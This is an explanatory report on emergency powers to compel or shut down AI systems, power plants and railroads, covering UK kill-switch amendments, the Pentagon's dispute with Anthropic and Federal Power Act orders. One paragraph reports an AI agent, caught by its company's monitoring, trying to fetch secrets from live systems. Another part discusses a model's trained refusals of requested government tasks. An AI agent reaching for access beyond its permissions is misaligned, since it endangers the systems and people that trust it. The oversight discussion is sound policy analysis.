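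Some MPs want to use the same Bill to create an explicit power to shut down AI systems. The Labour MP Alex Sobel drafted a clause under which regulations could give ministers "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of a data center, or an AI system in one, during an AI security or operational emergency (Sobel, in *Alex Sobel's amendment*). Eleven MPs backed the clause, and operators could have challenged an order in the High Court, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*.

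In September 2026, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar power in the House of Lords. He called it a "vital safety net," according to IT Pro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*. Sobel planned a separate AI Security Bill, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*.

Ministers have no standing power to order an AI shutdown, but under Part 2 of the Act they could probably order a British data center to close if an AI system inside it threatened serious damage to human welfare. Part 2 lets them make regulations that prohibit activities, requisition property and give themselves a power of direction. According to the Egyptian news site El Balad, Clement-Jones argued that the government has no clear legal power to order a shutdown. His amendment would save the time needed to make regulations and remove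 some of the legal doubt.

The government rejected a "kill switch" for dangerous AI, arguing that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the model remained available or developers built it elsewhere, according to a BBC report relayed in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). This is a good objection when the danger comes from a model running on servers in several countries. It is much weaker when the fault is in the software of one British waterworks, because a local shutdown would stop the harm if crews could still treat the water.

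Ministers then moved closer to their critics' position. On 12 October, the AI minister, Narayan, told the Commons that the government was planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm, and that it might strengthen the Bill against loss of control (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, complained that he had offered "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (IT Pro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

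A week later, on 19 October according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the government tabled an amendment on AI cyber incidents. Commentators disagree about its reach. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) argued that the amendment would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models, and punish those that refuse. A developer could fall under the rules because a British energy company used its model. Smith also warned that Britain depends on American and Chinese models, and cited research that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of releases in Britain compared with the United States.

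In *Cyber security*, Miller thought the clause was too weak. He described it as a power to gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, with near misses reported voluntarily if at all. While monitoring its own AI agents, Miller's company once caught one trying to fetch secrets from its live systems. The company's defences stopped the agent, so there was no incident to report. In November, the MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would capture, and he replied that he might have to write to her.

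## Ordering a company to supply under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the U.S. president order a company to supply goods or services for national defense while the company keeps and runs its own plant. The part of the act that let the government requisition property has lapsed, but federal agencies still routinely use the power to order supplies, mostly to get military equipment on time. In February 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth threatened to use this power in a new way, to make the AI company Anthropic supply its model Claude without the company's limits on military use.

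### Findings and rated orders

Title I of the Act contains the compulsory powers. To use them, the president must judge an order to be "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense." The Act's definition of national defense includes protecting and restoring critical infrastructure, so an order for pumps to restart a flooded waterworks could qualify.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must also find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to defense, and that the government cannot otherwise get enough of it without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Under the Act's wording, this finding is required only for attempts to control the general distribution of a material. An official would need it to ration the country's pumps, for example, but not to order 20 pumps from one factory.

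Under a 2012 executive order, cabinet secretaries can issue supply orders on the president's behalf. The Secretary of Energy handles energy supplies, the Secretary of Transportation handles civil transport, and the Secretary of Commerce handles most industrial goods. Commerce's regulations set out what buyers and suppliers must do.

A rated order looks much like an ordinary purchase order. It includes a priority rating, a delivery date, a signature, and a statement that the supplier must follow the regulations. Most rated orders are rated DO. Orders for a few of the most important programs are rated DX, which takes precedence over DO, and both take precedence over unrated orders. The supplier must accept the order, schedule its work to meet the delivery date, and pass the rating on to its own suppliers when it orders the parts it needs.

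### Refusals, penalties and lawsuits

A supplier has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. In an emergency, the buyer can demand an answer within hours. A supplier that cannot meet the delivery date must say so and offer the earliest date it can meet.

According to Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, the regulations also let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, or an order from a buyer who will not meet the company's regular terms of sale or payment. Both grounds apply "unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise," so the government can remove them.

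Willfully disobeying an order under Title I is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The government can also ask a court for an injunction. A company that thinks an order is unlawful would therefore probably comply under protest and ask a judge to block it. Rozenshtein credits this point to the lawyer Charlie Bullock.

Section 707 gives companies a defense against claims for damages or penalties that result directly or indirectly from complying with an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. In 1976 a federal appeals court held that this defense could cover McDonnell Douglas, which had delivered airliners late to Eastern Air Lines because the Pentagon wanted military work done first. But the Supreme Court held in *Hercules v. United States* (1996) that section 707 does not oblige the government to reimburse a company that has to pay anyway.

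### One order in a supplier's queue

Suppose a factory makes 10 large pumps a week and has orders from three private customers. On the Monday of week 1, a federal agency sends it a DO-rated order for 20 pumps, due at the end of week 4.

| Customer | Pumps | Due at end of | Finished without the rated order | Finished with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brewery | 20 | Week 2 | Week 2 | Week 2 |
| Federal agency | 20 | Week 4 | | Week 4 |
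| Irrigation company | 30 | Week 5 | Week 5 | Week 7 |
| Paper mill | 20 | Week 7 | Week 7 | Week 9 |

The brewery keeps its place in the schedule because the factory has to rearrange orders only as far as the agency's delivery date requires. The factory builds the agency's pumps in weeks 3 and 4, so the irrigation company and the paper mill each wait two weeks longer. If the agency had asked for all 20 pumps by the end of week 1, the factory would have had to refuse that date and offer the end of week 2, and meeting that later date would have displaced the brewery.

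The irrigation company's contract sets a charge of $25,000 for each week of delay, so the company claims $50,000 for two weeks. The factory can rely on section 707 because the rated order caused the delay. If a broken crane then delayed the factory by another week, it would probably have to pay the charge for that week.

The factory also needs 20 motors by the start of week 3, but its motor supplier has quoted six weeks. The factory sends the supplier a rated order of its own, and the supplier delays another customer's order to fill it. This works well as long as a supplier in the chain has the capacity. If no plant in the country can make the motors by week 3, the agency will get its pumps late despite the rating.

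### Allocation

The Act also lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on conditions he considers necessary or appropriate for national defense. Under Commerce Department regulations, an official can order a company to reserve capacity for future rated orders or to take or refrain from particular actions, and can limit how much of a material anyone may use for a given purpose. Under the regulations, allocation is a fallback for shortages that priority ratings cannot solve.

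During the Korean War, the government used allocation to divide aluminum and copper between military and civilian factories. Rozenshtein also counts the redirection of vaccines and test kits during the Covid-19 pandemic as allocation. But he cites a study in which James Baker, a former military appeals judge, found that presidents have barely used the power since the 1950s. Courts have therefore had little chance to decide how far its conditions can go.

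### Subsidies and voluntary agreements

Title III lets the government offer loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to companies that expand production, and companies can decline these offers. President Trump used Title III in April 2026 to support natural gas supply. Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for the Act since the 2020 fiscal year, $10 billion of it in the 2021 pandemic relief law, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Defense Department requested another $30.4 billion for 2027.

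In *The Defense Production Act*, a critique for the free-market Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that presidents of both parties have used an increasingly broad idea of national defense to subsidize favored industries. This criticism applies mainly to Title III. For an official facing a blackout, Title III's weakness is that a new factory may take years to build.

Title VII also lets the government make joint plans with private companies that consent. Trump invoked this power in June 2026 to bring munitions makers together over production bottlenecks, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. Officials can use such agreements to learn what the companies are able to make before writing a compulsory order.

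### Expiry and renewal

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it. Those provisions lapsed in October 2025. In November, Congress revived them until 30 January 2026, the day a stopgap spending law also expired, and it later extended them to 30 September 2026.

The Act's status in December 2026 is unconfirmed. Another stopgap spending law, signed on 2 September, runs to 11 December, but that date does not show whether the law extended the Act. An official who wants to issue a rated order should check section 717 for the expiry date, and any law Congress has passed since. During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new orders under Title I, but section 707 still protects companies, and the military can still place compulsory orders under the Selective Service Act.

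The DPA Modernization Act would extend the Defense Production Act to 30 September 2031 and limit the priority power in Title I to declared national emergencies, declared natural disasters and public health emergencies. A secretary who wanted to compel an AI company would then have to tie the order to one of these, which might not be hard because presidents often declare national emergencies. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill by 41 votes to none in April 2026, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate.

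### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

American intelligence and defense agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The company received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

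In the autumn of 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

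Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department or its partners. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since he would be compelling supply from a company as essential after threatening to exclude it as a danger to national security.

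Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company. Hegseth did not carry out the threat to use the Defense Production Act. On 3 March he signed the formal determinations, and the department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. On 4 March the official negotiating with Amodei emailed him about a new contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

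### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged the designations in different courts. One of the laws, section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the designation under that section, along with the wider bans, on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and given it no proper chance to respond. She also held that section 3252 was aimed at covert sabotage, not an open disagreement over contract terms.

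The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., declined in April to pause this designation, though the court accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the law did not require a bad motive.

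Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon could reasonably worry a defense system relying on Claude might "fail to engage." In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that Congress had meant to guard against threats such as foreign sabotage. She thought the ruling would force a contractor to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being labeled a national security threat, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

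The California injunction remained in place, but so did the designation under the 2018 law, so military contractors still could not use Claude in work the designation covered. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the department had chosen its conclusion first and supplied the reasons afterwards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November, the government opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's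 Case Next?*).

Neither court decided what the government could have compelled Anthropic to do under the Defense Production Act, so the rulings do not settle what it could compel another company to do.

### What Title I could require of an AI company

Hegseth never specified what an order would contain. Rozenshtein, a law professor writing the day after the meeting, argued that whether the government could defend an order depends on what it demands. The easiest demand to defend is priority access to the product that everyone else buys. If Anthropic had too few servers to serve all its customers, the government could require it to process the military's requests first. Agencies already use rated orders for software and computing services, and this kind of access was not in dispute.

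A demand for the same model under different contract terms is harder to judge. The government could argue that Claude without the two restrictions is the same product because its model weights and abilities are the same. Anthropic could answer that the restrictions are part of what it sells and that it offers nobody a version without them. It could also argue that they are regular terms of sale, especially since the Pentagon had accepted them in earlier contracts. That argument would give Anthropic a ground for refusing a rated order, at least until Commerce directed otherwise.

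The government's best reply is to rely on its allocation power instead of its priority power. Congress let the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary, and a condition that the supplier drop two restrictions fits those words fairly naturally. The government also has a democratic argument, because Congress and the president, unlike a company's executives, are accountable for how the country fights. The America First Policy Institute argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a supplier the military depends on should not reserve control over lawful uses of its technology. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favors the government, though he agrees with Bullock that neither side is certain to win.

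Hegseth weakened the case for necessity when he told Amodei at the meeting that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. A judge would probably defer considerably to him on what national defense requires, but his lawyers would still have to explain why the country needed this particular company's model.

Retraining Claude to remove its built-in restrictions would be the hardest demand to justify. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and a company can normally refuse an order for something it does not supply. Some federal agencies have claimed they can compel companies to make unfamiliar products, but Baker argues that Congress would have needed to grant that power clearly. The government could point out that the Act's definition of services includes developing a critical technology item, which might cover retraining. However, Rozenshtein expects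 courts to be wary of reading such a broad power into ambiguous words, particularly after the Supreme Court's February 2026 tariff ruling.

He compares forced retraining with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of those requests because Congress had chosen not to grant the power. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a general law that lets courts issue orders in support of their existing jurisdiction, so the government would have a stronger basis under the Defense Production Act. Anthropic could still raise a free speech objection that Apple's case did not settle. If choosing how a model responds is editorial judgment, an order to retrain it might compel the company to express values it rejects.

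The government can threaten a company into complying before a judge considers any of these questions. By the time of the meeting, other AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Rozenshtein suggested that legal uncertainty might be useful to the government. The threat did not work on Anthropic, however, and the government then punished the company in a way that removed the product it had been trying to obtain.

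### What the government would gain from compelled supply

Once the pump factory delivers its 20 pumps, the agency doesn't need the factory again until something breaks. A delivered AI model is similar in that the supplier no longer controls it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, a version of Claude installed on the military's systems is static, and Anthropic cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The ban on two uses was only a contractual promise that the company had no technical means to enforce, so an order removing it could have immediately given the military more freedom to use the model.

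That freedom would not have covered tasks the model refused to do. The appeals court relied on evidence that restrictions trained into Claude had kept it from doing tasks government users requested. An order to change the contract would not alter those responses. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a related problem in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of their prompts. Anthropic resolved it by working with the agency and outside partners, which would have been much harder if the company had been resisting.

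The government depends even more on the company when it uses a commercial model over the internet, because the company supplies the servers, the staff and the safeguards, some of which can intervene while the model is in use. A rated order puts the government ahead of other customers, but the company still runs the service.

Compelled retraining would require the company's researchers to do work that many of them might oppose. The order would bind the company, but its researchers could resign. If they stayed, officials would struggle to judge whether they had done the work well. The military tests each new model by giving it prompts that resemble real tasks and comparing the responses with earlier results. These tests would probably expose a model that still refused to select targets, but they might miss one that had become slightly worse at recognizing civilians.

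The government's arguments in California make this problem worse. After its lawyers gave up the claim that Anthropic could interfere with an installed model, they argued that the company might supply a "poisoned" new version. Lin found no evidence for this. But if the department believed it, it should not have wanted a new version made under compulsion. It could refuse to install the update, but it would then be left with the old model, whose restrictions were the reason for the order.

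An order might require documentation and help from support staff as well as the model, because the Act's definition of materials includes technical information and services needed to use the materials. Officials could then train their own engineers while the company was still cooperating. It is less certain that the definition covers the code and data used to train a model, and without those the engineers would find it hard to reproduce the company's work.

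Infrastructure is an easier case. Suppose a city's water company uses a hosted AI model to run its treatment works, and the developer decides to withdraw the model in 30 days, but no replacement will be ready for six months. A rated order to keep supplying the existing service would protect critical infrastructure. The developer's shareholders might object, but its engineers already know how to run the model and would only have to keep it running.

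If the same model began adding too much chlorine to the water, the city would need someone to find out why. A rated order could put the city's request ahead of every other customer's, but it would help little if the developer's engineers did not understand the fault either.

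## Emergency orders to power plants and data centers

The Secretary of Energy can direct an electricity grid in an emergency, but no American law clearly lets the government seize one in peacetime. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which dates from 1935, lets the secretary order companies to generate or deliver electricity in an emergency, while the companies continue to own and run their plants. Secretaries have mostly used Section 202(c) for storms and heat waves. Since May 2025, Secretary Chris Wright has also used it to stop old coal plants from closing and to let grid operators call on data centers' backup generators.

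### What section 202(c) allows

Under the U.S. Code, the secretary can issue an order during a war, or after finding an emergency caused by a sudden increase in demand, by a shortage of electricity, equipment, fuel or water, or by "other causes." The secretary can act without a request, notice or a hearing. Requests usually come from a utility or a grid operator, the organization that balances supply and demand across a region.

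The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026) describes the power as broad discretion to require almost any temporary change in how the electricity system operates. Between 2000 and 2024, secretaries used it either to make particular power plants run or to connect the Texas grid to neighboring grids. In May 2025, Wright used it to order Puerto Rico's utility to clear vegetation around its power lines.

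Running a plant in an emergency can break the pollution limits in its permits. If an order might cause this, it can require the plant to run only during the hours needed to meet the emergency, and it expires after at most 90 days. The secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, after consulting the federal agency responsible for the environmental rule. A company that breaks such a rule because the order requires it is not liable, even if a court later sets the order aside. The statute sets no fixed time limit for orders that do not conflict with environmental rules.

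The companies involved first try to agree on who pays. If they cannot, federal regulators can set "just and reasonable" terms, including compensation.

From 2000 to 1 October 2026, secretaries used section 202(c) in response to 39 events, 23 of them related to weather. During a Texas heat wave in September 2023, one order applied for only four hours on each of two days. A series of orders kept two coal units in Virginia available from June 2017 to March 2019 while a company built a power line.

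Some orders are precautionary. In July 2025 PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., asked for permission to run an oil-fired plant in Maryland beyond its sulfur dioxide limits. PJM estimated that the plant had 80 hours of running time left for the year in July and about 80 in October, so it had apparently not run in between.

### Grid security emergencies under section 215A

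Congress added a separate power, section 215A, in 2015. It covers cyberattacks, electromagnetic pulses and geomagnetic storms (solar disturbances of the Earth's magnetic field) that threaten the electronics the grid depends on. The definition, published on the government's GovInfo site, expressly includes software and data among those electronics.

The president must first give the energy secretary a written directive or determination that identifies the emergency. According to the Energy Department's rules in the electronic Code of Federal Regulations, the secretary can then issue orders to any owner, user or operator of critical electric infrastructure. The orders last up to 15 days, and the secretary can reissue them if the president confirms in writing that the emergency continues.

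No president appears to have declared a grid security emergency, so nobody knows how quickly the procedure would work. It also may not cover some AI failures. An intruder's use of an AI system to open circuit breakers would be a "malicious act using electronic communication," but if a utility's own software opened them because of a fault, the secretary would probably have to rely on section 202(c) instead.

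### The J.H. Campbell plant

Consumers Energy, a Michigan utility, planned to close its 1,420-megawatt J.H. Campbell coal plant on 31 May 2025. Michigan's utility regulator had approved the plan after a year-long contested process, according to the law firm Benesch's *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE’s Use Of Emergency Authority To Prevent Coal Plant* (2026). The regional grid operator, MISO, had confirmed that the company had enough replacement capacity.

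On 23 May, eight days before the closure, Wright ordered MISO and Consumers to keep the plant available for 90 days. MISO does not appear to have asked for the order. Wright has since renewed it six times, most recently to 12 February 2027, according to FOX 17's *Energy Department orders Michigan coal plant to remain available amid Midwest grid*. The seven orders cover 630 days in total.

The latest order requires Consumers Energy to keep the plant ready to run, but not to run it constantly. MISO uses economic dispatch, which means it calls on cheaper plants first where it can.

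By 30 June 2026, complying with the orders had cost Consumers $259 million more than the $239 million the plant had earned from MISO's market since the first order, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE Orders Campbell Coal Plant Kept Available Into 2027*. The company expected to claim $303 million for the period to 30 September, according to UA.News' *US Department of Energy issues seventh order preventing Michigan coal plant closure*. That averages about $610,000 a day since the first order, but about $480,000 a day over the last three months of the period. Consumers is trying to recover the money from customers in Michigan and 10 other states, Grist's *A federal judge just told Trump there's no ‘emergency' to justify keeping* reported.

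Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and several environmental groups challenged the first order in court. On 11 September 2026, a three-judge panel of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., unanimously ruled for them. Judge Cornelia Pillard called section 202(c) "a narrow, last-resort backstop," according to CBS News' *Federal court rejects Trump order keeping west Michigan coal plant open*.

According to Benesch, the court held that section 202(c) covers only threats to the grid so urgent that the Energy Department, not a state, has to act at once. It found that the department had made vague claims about summer shortages without showing how severe or likely they were, or when and where they might happen. The department had also warned that most regions would face unacceptable risks within five years, but the court said that states, utilities and grid operators routinely handle such risks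 through planning. A state regulator or a utility can also use section 202(b) of the Act to ask for a federal order making a company sell or exchange electricity.

Campbell stayed open despite the ruling. The panel had struck down only the first order, which had expired more than a year earlier, and challenges to the renewals were still pending. The department asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 13 November Wright issued the seventh order. CBS News' *Defying court order, Energy Department forces Michigan coal plant to stay open* called this defiance of the court. But a petition for rehearing normally delays a ruling's formal effect, so the department could argue that it was free to act in the meantime. It could say little against the panel's reasoning, which applies almost as well to the renewals as to the first order.

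A coalition of states led by West Virginia supported the department's request, arguing that the panel had restricted the department's powers "at a hard moment for the grid" (Lotshaw (2026), *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*). Michigan and the environmental groups opposed it on 18 November (Mehta (2026), *Michigan Urges DC Circ. To Reject DOE Coal Plan Rehearing*). The full court had not yet decided whether to take the case.

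### Reliability or planning?

Wright has used the same power to keep five other coal plants and a gas and oil plant from closing. He argues that the country needs plants that can generate on demand in any weather, and that keeping coal plants available "has prevented blackouts and likely saved lives." The Energy Department also points to an official review of the previous winter's severe cold, including Winter Storm Fern in January 2026.

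Demand for electricity is growing quickly, partly because of data centers. In a July 2025 report, the department modeled the grid in 2030 and estimated that the expected time when supply falls short of demand would rise from 8.1 to 817 hours a year if power companies closed plants as planned. Even if no plants closed, it would rise to about 270 hours. The department did not present these figures as forecasts of blackouts, because demand could not grow that much without more generation.

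There is also a practical argument for acting before a shortage begins. Once a plant closes, its staff find other jobs and its owner stops buying coal, so it might not be able to run when the next cold snap comes. A Justice Department lawyer told the appeals court that the secretary does not have to wait for a blackout, according to S&P Global.

Critics object that Wright is using a temporary power to decide which plants the country should have. Jennifer Danis, a lawyer who filed a brief in the Campbell case, makes this argument in The Regulatory Review's *The Energy Department Is Trying to Rewrite the Federal Power Act*. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which assesses the grid, had found that MISO's region faced an "elevated" risk of shortages in summer 2025, and the first order relied on that finding. NERC had put all of New England and almost all of the Midwest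 in the same category, so the finding did not show that the grid needed Campbell in particular. For summer 2026, NERC lowered the risk to "normal" without counting Campbell among the region's expected resources.

The department's own explanations support the critics. When it renewed the orders, it wrote that emergency conditions were likely to continue "in subsequent years," which is hard to reconcile with a temporary power. Its 1981 rules made utilities responsible for solving long-term shortages. Michigan's regulator and MISO had already considered the reasonable worry about losing plants too early, and Consumers had arranged replacements. Wright has published little evidence that Campbell itself prevented a blackout.

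Two bills in Congress would narrow the power. One would allow an order delaying a plant's retirement only if the grid operator requests it and nothing else could meet the emergency. The other would limit section 202(c) to emergencies that exist or will occur within six months and make every order expire after 90 days.

### Backup generators at data centers

Data centers keep backup generators, often diesel, to stay running when the grid fails. Switching to them during a shortage leaves more grid electricity for other customers. If a region expects demand of 50,000 megawatts but has only 49,800 available, moving 300 megawatts of data center demand onto generators covers the shortfall.

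Wright wrote to grid operators on 22 January 2026, offering emergency orders that would let them use this backup power. He set two conditions: the grid must have too few generators of its own available, and the backup generators must not belong to critical facilities. Seven operators asked for and received orders in January and February: PJM, the Texas operator ERCOT, two Duke Energy companies in the Carolinas, and three utilities in Florida.

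PJM obtained another order for a heat wave in May. Hoplamazian reports in *Power grids can't handle AI boom as summer heat triggers emergency orders* that it asked for orders twice more in July. The Southwest Power Pool, whose territory runs from Montana to Louisiana, also received one. These orders authorize a grid operator to tell data centers and other large users to switch, but the operator decides whether that is necessary.

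PJM came close to using the authority in early July, when demand on its system set a record. It warned large users to be ready to switch within 15 minutes, but never gave the instruction. Both PJM and the Southwest Power Pool told Hoplamazian that they had not used the authority. Other operators may have used it, and in October the Congressional Research Service still considered the extent of its use unclear.

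That summer, a group of data centers in Northern Virginia abruptly switched from the grid to backup power, removing about 3% of demand. The sudden drop changed the grid's frequency, and voltage disturbances reached as far as Chicago. PJM therefore needs to control when data centers switch and how many do so at once. It has proposed a registry of large users and a rule that would let it move some of them off the grid in an emergency.

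### Why companies comply

Campbell shows why an order can work without officials entering the plant. When Wright acted, the staff who knew how to run the plant were still there, and MISO already had a system for telling it when to generate. The order required the plant to keep generating power, as it had for decades.

Consumers also had good reasons to obey. The utility depends on regulators for permission to charge customers, so it would gain little from fighting the federal government over a plant whose costs it might recover. The statute also protects it from environmental penalties while it complies. Data centers have to spend money to run their generators, but Ari Peskoe, an electricity law specialist at Harvard, told Hoplamazian that the arrangement was "probably a win-win" because it could prevent an outage and the bad publicity that would follow.

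The financial incentive may weaken, because on 1 October 2026 the federal electricity regulator rejected a plan for recovering the costs of Centralia, a coal plant in Washington state that Wright had also ordered to stay available. Owners of affected plants have filed objections to the orders, according to UA.News, but none appears to have refused to keep a plant available.

Nobody knows how well section 202(c) would work against an owner who refused an order. The secretary could ask a court to enforce the order, but the section does not let him take possession of the plant or send in his own crew. No order published since 2000 has required a power plant to reduce its output or stop. The section's wording also does not clearly cover cutting off a data center's electricity to stop an AI system.

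A company could also be willing to obey an order but unable to. Suppose an AI system controls a fleet of large batteries, and 12 employees oversee it. During a heat wave, the secretary orders the company to send as much power as possible to the grid from 5 p.m. to 9 p.m. If the software accepts a new schedule, the order should work as well as the ones at Campbell. If a fault makes the software keep charging the batteries instead, the company will still be legally required to deliver the power, but the employees will have to find a way to run the batteries without the software before the evening peak ends.

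## Taking over the American railroads, 1917 to 1920

The U.S. government took possession of most of the country's railroads to move troops and supplies for the First World War, and ran them from 28 December 1917 to 1 March 1920. President Woodrow Wilson acted under a statute, and his officials changed how the railroads worked by choosing routes, moving freight cars from one company's tracks to another's, and setting wages and fares. President Truman later seized the steel mills without a statute and left them running as before.

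At the end of 1916 the American railroad system consisted of 2,905 companies with 397,014 miles of track and about 1.7 million employees (McAdoo 1918, *Report to the President*). William McAdoo was the first head of the United States Railroad Administration, the agency that ran the lines.

### The congestion of late 1917

After the United States entered the war in April 1917, factories and exporters sent more freight toward the Atlantic ports than the eastern railroads could deliver. Nobody coordinated the trains with the ships, so loaded cars stood in the yards and were used for storage. When McAdoo took charge, the eastern lines held about 180,000 more loaded cars than normal. *Railroads and Government* (Dixon, 1922), an early history by a Princeton economist, reports that there was no congestion west of Chicago.

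Government departments had made the problem worse. Almost any official could attach a priority tag to a shipment, and at times more than 80% of freight had one. Railway Age's *The Great Railroad War*, a review of a history by Daniels, puts the figure as high as 85% in some regions. With so much freight tagged, yard crews could not use the tags to decide what to move first. The Army and Navy had also taken many coastal ships, so the ships' usual cargo went by rail. Locomotives were overdue for an overhaul, and an exceptionally cold winter blocked port terminals.

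### Why the companies did not pool their traffic

The railroads had tried to solve the problem themselves. On 11 April 1917, nearly 700 executives pledged to put competition aside and run their lines as "a continental railway system" until the war ended. Five of them formed the Railroads' War Board, which cut passenger trains, sent empty box cars where shippers needed them, and persuaded shippers to fill each car.

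But each company still kept its own customers. Suppose one line to New York is jammed while a rival's has room. Moving 100 carloads to the rival would relieve the jam, but at $60 a carload it would cost the first company $6,000 in revenue. The companies couldn't legally agree to share the money because the Interstate Commerce Act banned such pooling, and antitrust law made any wider agreement risky. The War Board asked Attorney General Thomas Gregory to promise not to prosecute railroads that pooled, but according to Railway Age, he refused.

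The board waited until 24 November to order the eastern railroads to pool all their facilities and operate as one. By then the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator, was losing confidence in voluntary measures. In December it gave Congress a choice between taking over the railroads and suspending most antitrust laws for them, according to *When the Government Took Over the Railroads* (Martorelli, 2024), an article in the magazine Financial History.

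Dixon thinks the first option might have dealt with the traffic fairly well, but he finds the financial reasons for a takeover stronger. The railroads needed new capital just as the government was asking investors to put their savings into war bonds. On 1 December, two unions demanded raises of about 40%, which the companies could not easily pay without higher rates. By the end of the year, the War Board and many railroad managers were asking the government to run the lines as a single system.

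### From proclamation to command

Wilson relied on a clause in the Army Appropriations Act of 29 August 1916, the origin of the wartime transportation power now in the U.S. Code. It let him use the railroads for troops, war material and "such other purposes connected with the emergency as may be needful or desirable." The quoted words allowed him to run ordinary freight service too, which he needed to supply munitions factories with coal and their workers with food. The clause did not specify how to pay the owners.

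In *Government Assumption of Control of Transportation Systems* (1917), President Wilson justified the takeover by the need to organize transport under a single authority. He signed the proclamation on 26 December, and it took effect at noon on 28 December. The text, in the United States Railroad Administration's *Public Acts, Proclamations by the President* (1919), put every line in the government's possession "without further act or notice," so officials did not have to visit stations to take possession. It named McAdoo, the Secretary of the Treasury, as Director General of Railroads.

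At first the seizure was nominal. Company boards, officers and employees were to go on running the trains in their companies' names until McAdoo ordered otherwise. But his orders overrode those of federal and state regulators, and he used that authority at once, telling the railroads on 29 December to operate as one system, ignore their usual routes when another was quicker, and share terminals and equipment regardless of who owned them.

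On 4 January 1918, Wilson asked Congress to guarantee the companies' income and provide $500 million, according to the newspaper report *President Outlines Views in Address*. Congress did both in the Federal Control Act, which became law on 21 March, almost three months after McAdoo began running the railroads. The Act also let the president set freight rates and fares. Anyone who knowingly disobeyed an order or interfered with the railroads faced a fine of up to $5,000, and an individual could also go to prison for up to two years. Federal control had to end within 21 months after the formal proclamation of peace.

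Director General William McAdoo divided the country into regions, seven by the summer of 1918, and put an experienced railroad executive in charge of each. For example, Hale Holden, president of the Chicago, Burlington and Quincy Railroad and a former member of the War Board, became regional director for the lines running from Chicago and Kansas City toward California. Below the regional directors, federal managers ran single large railroads or groups of smaller ones.

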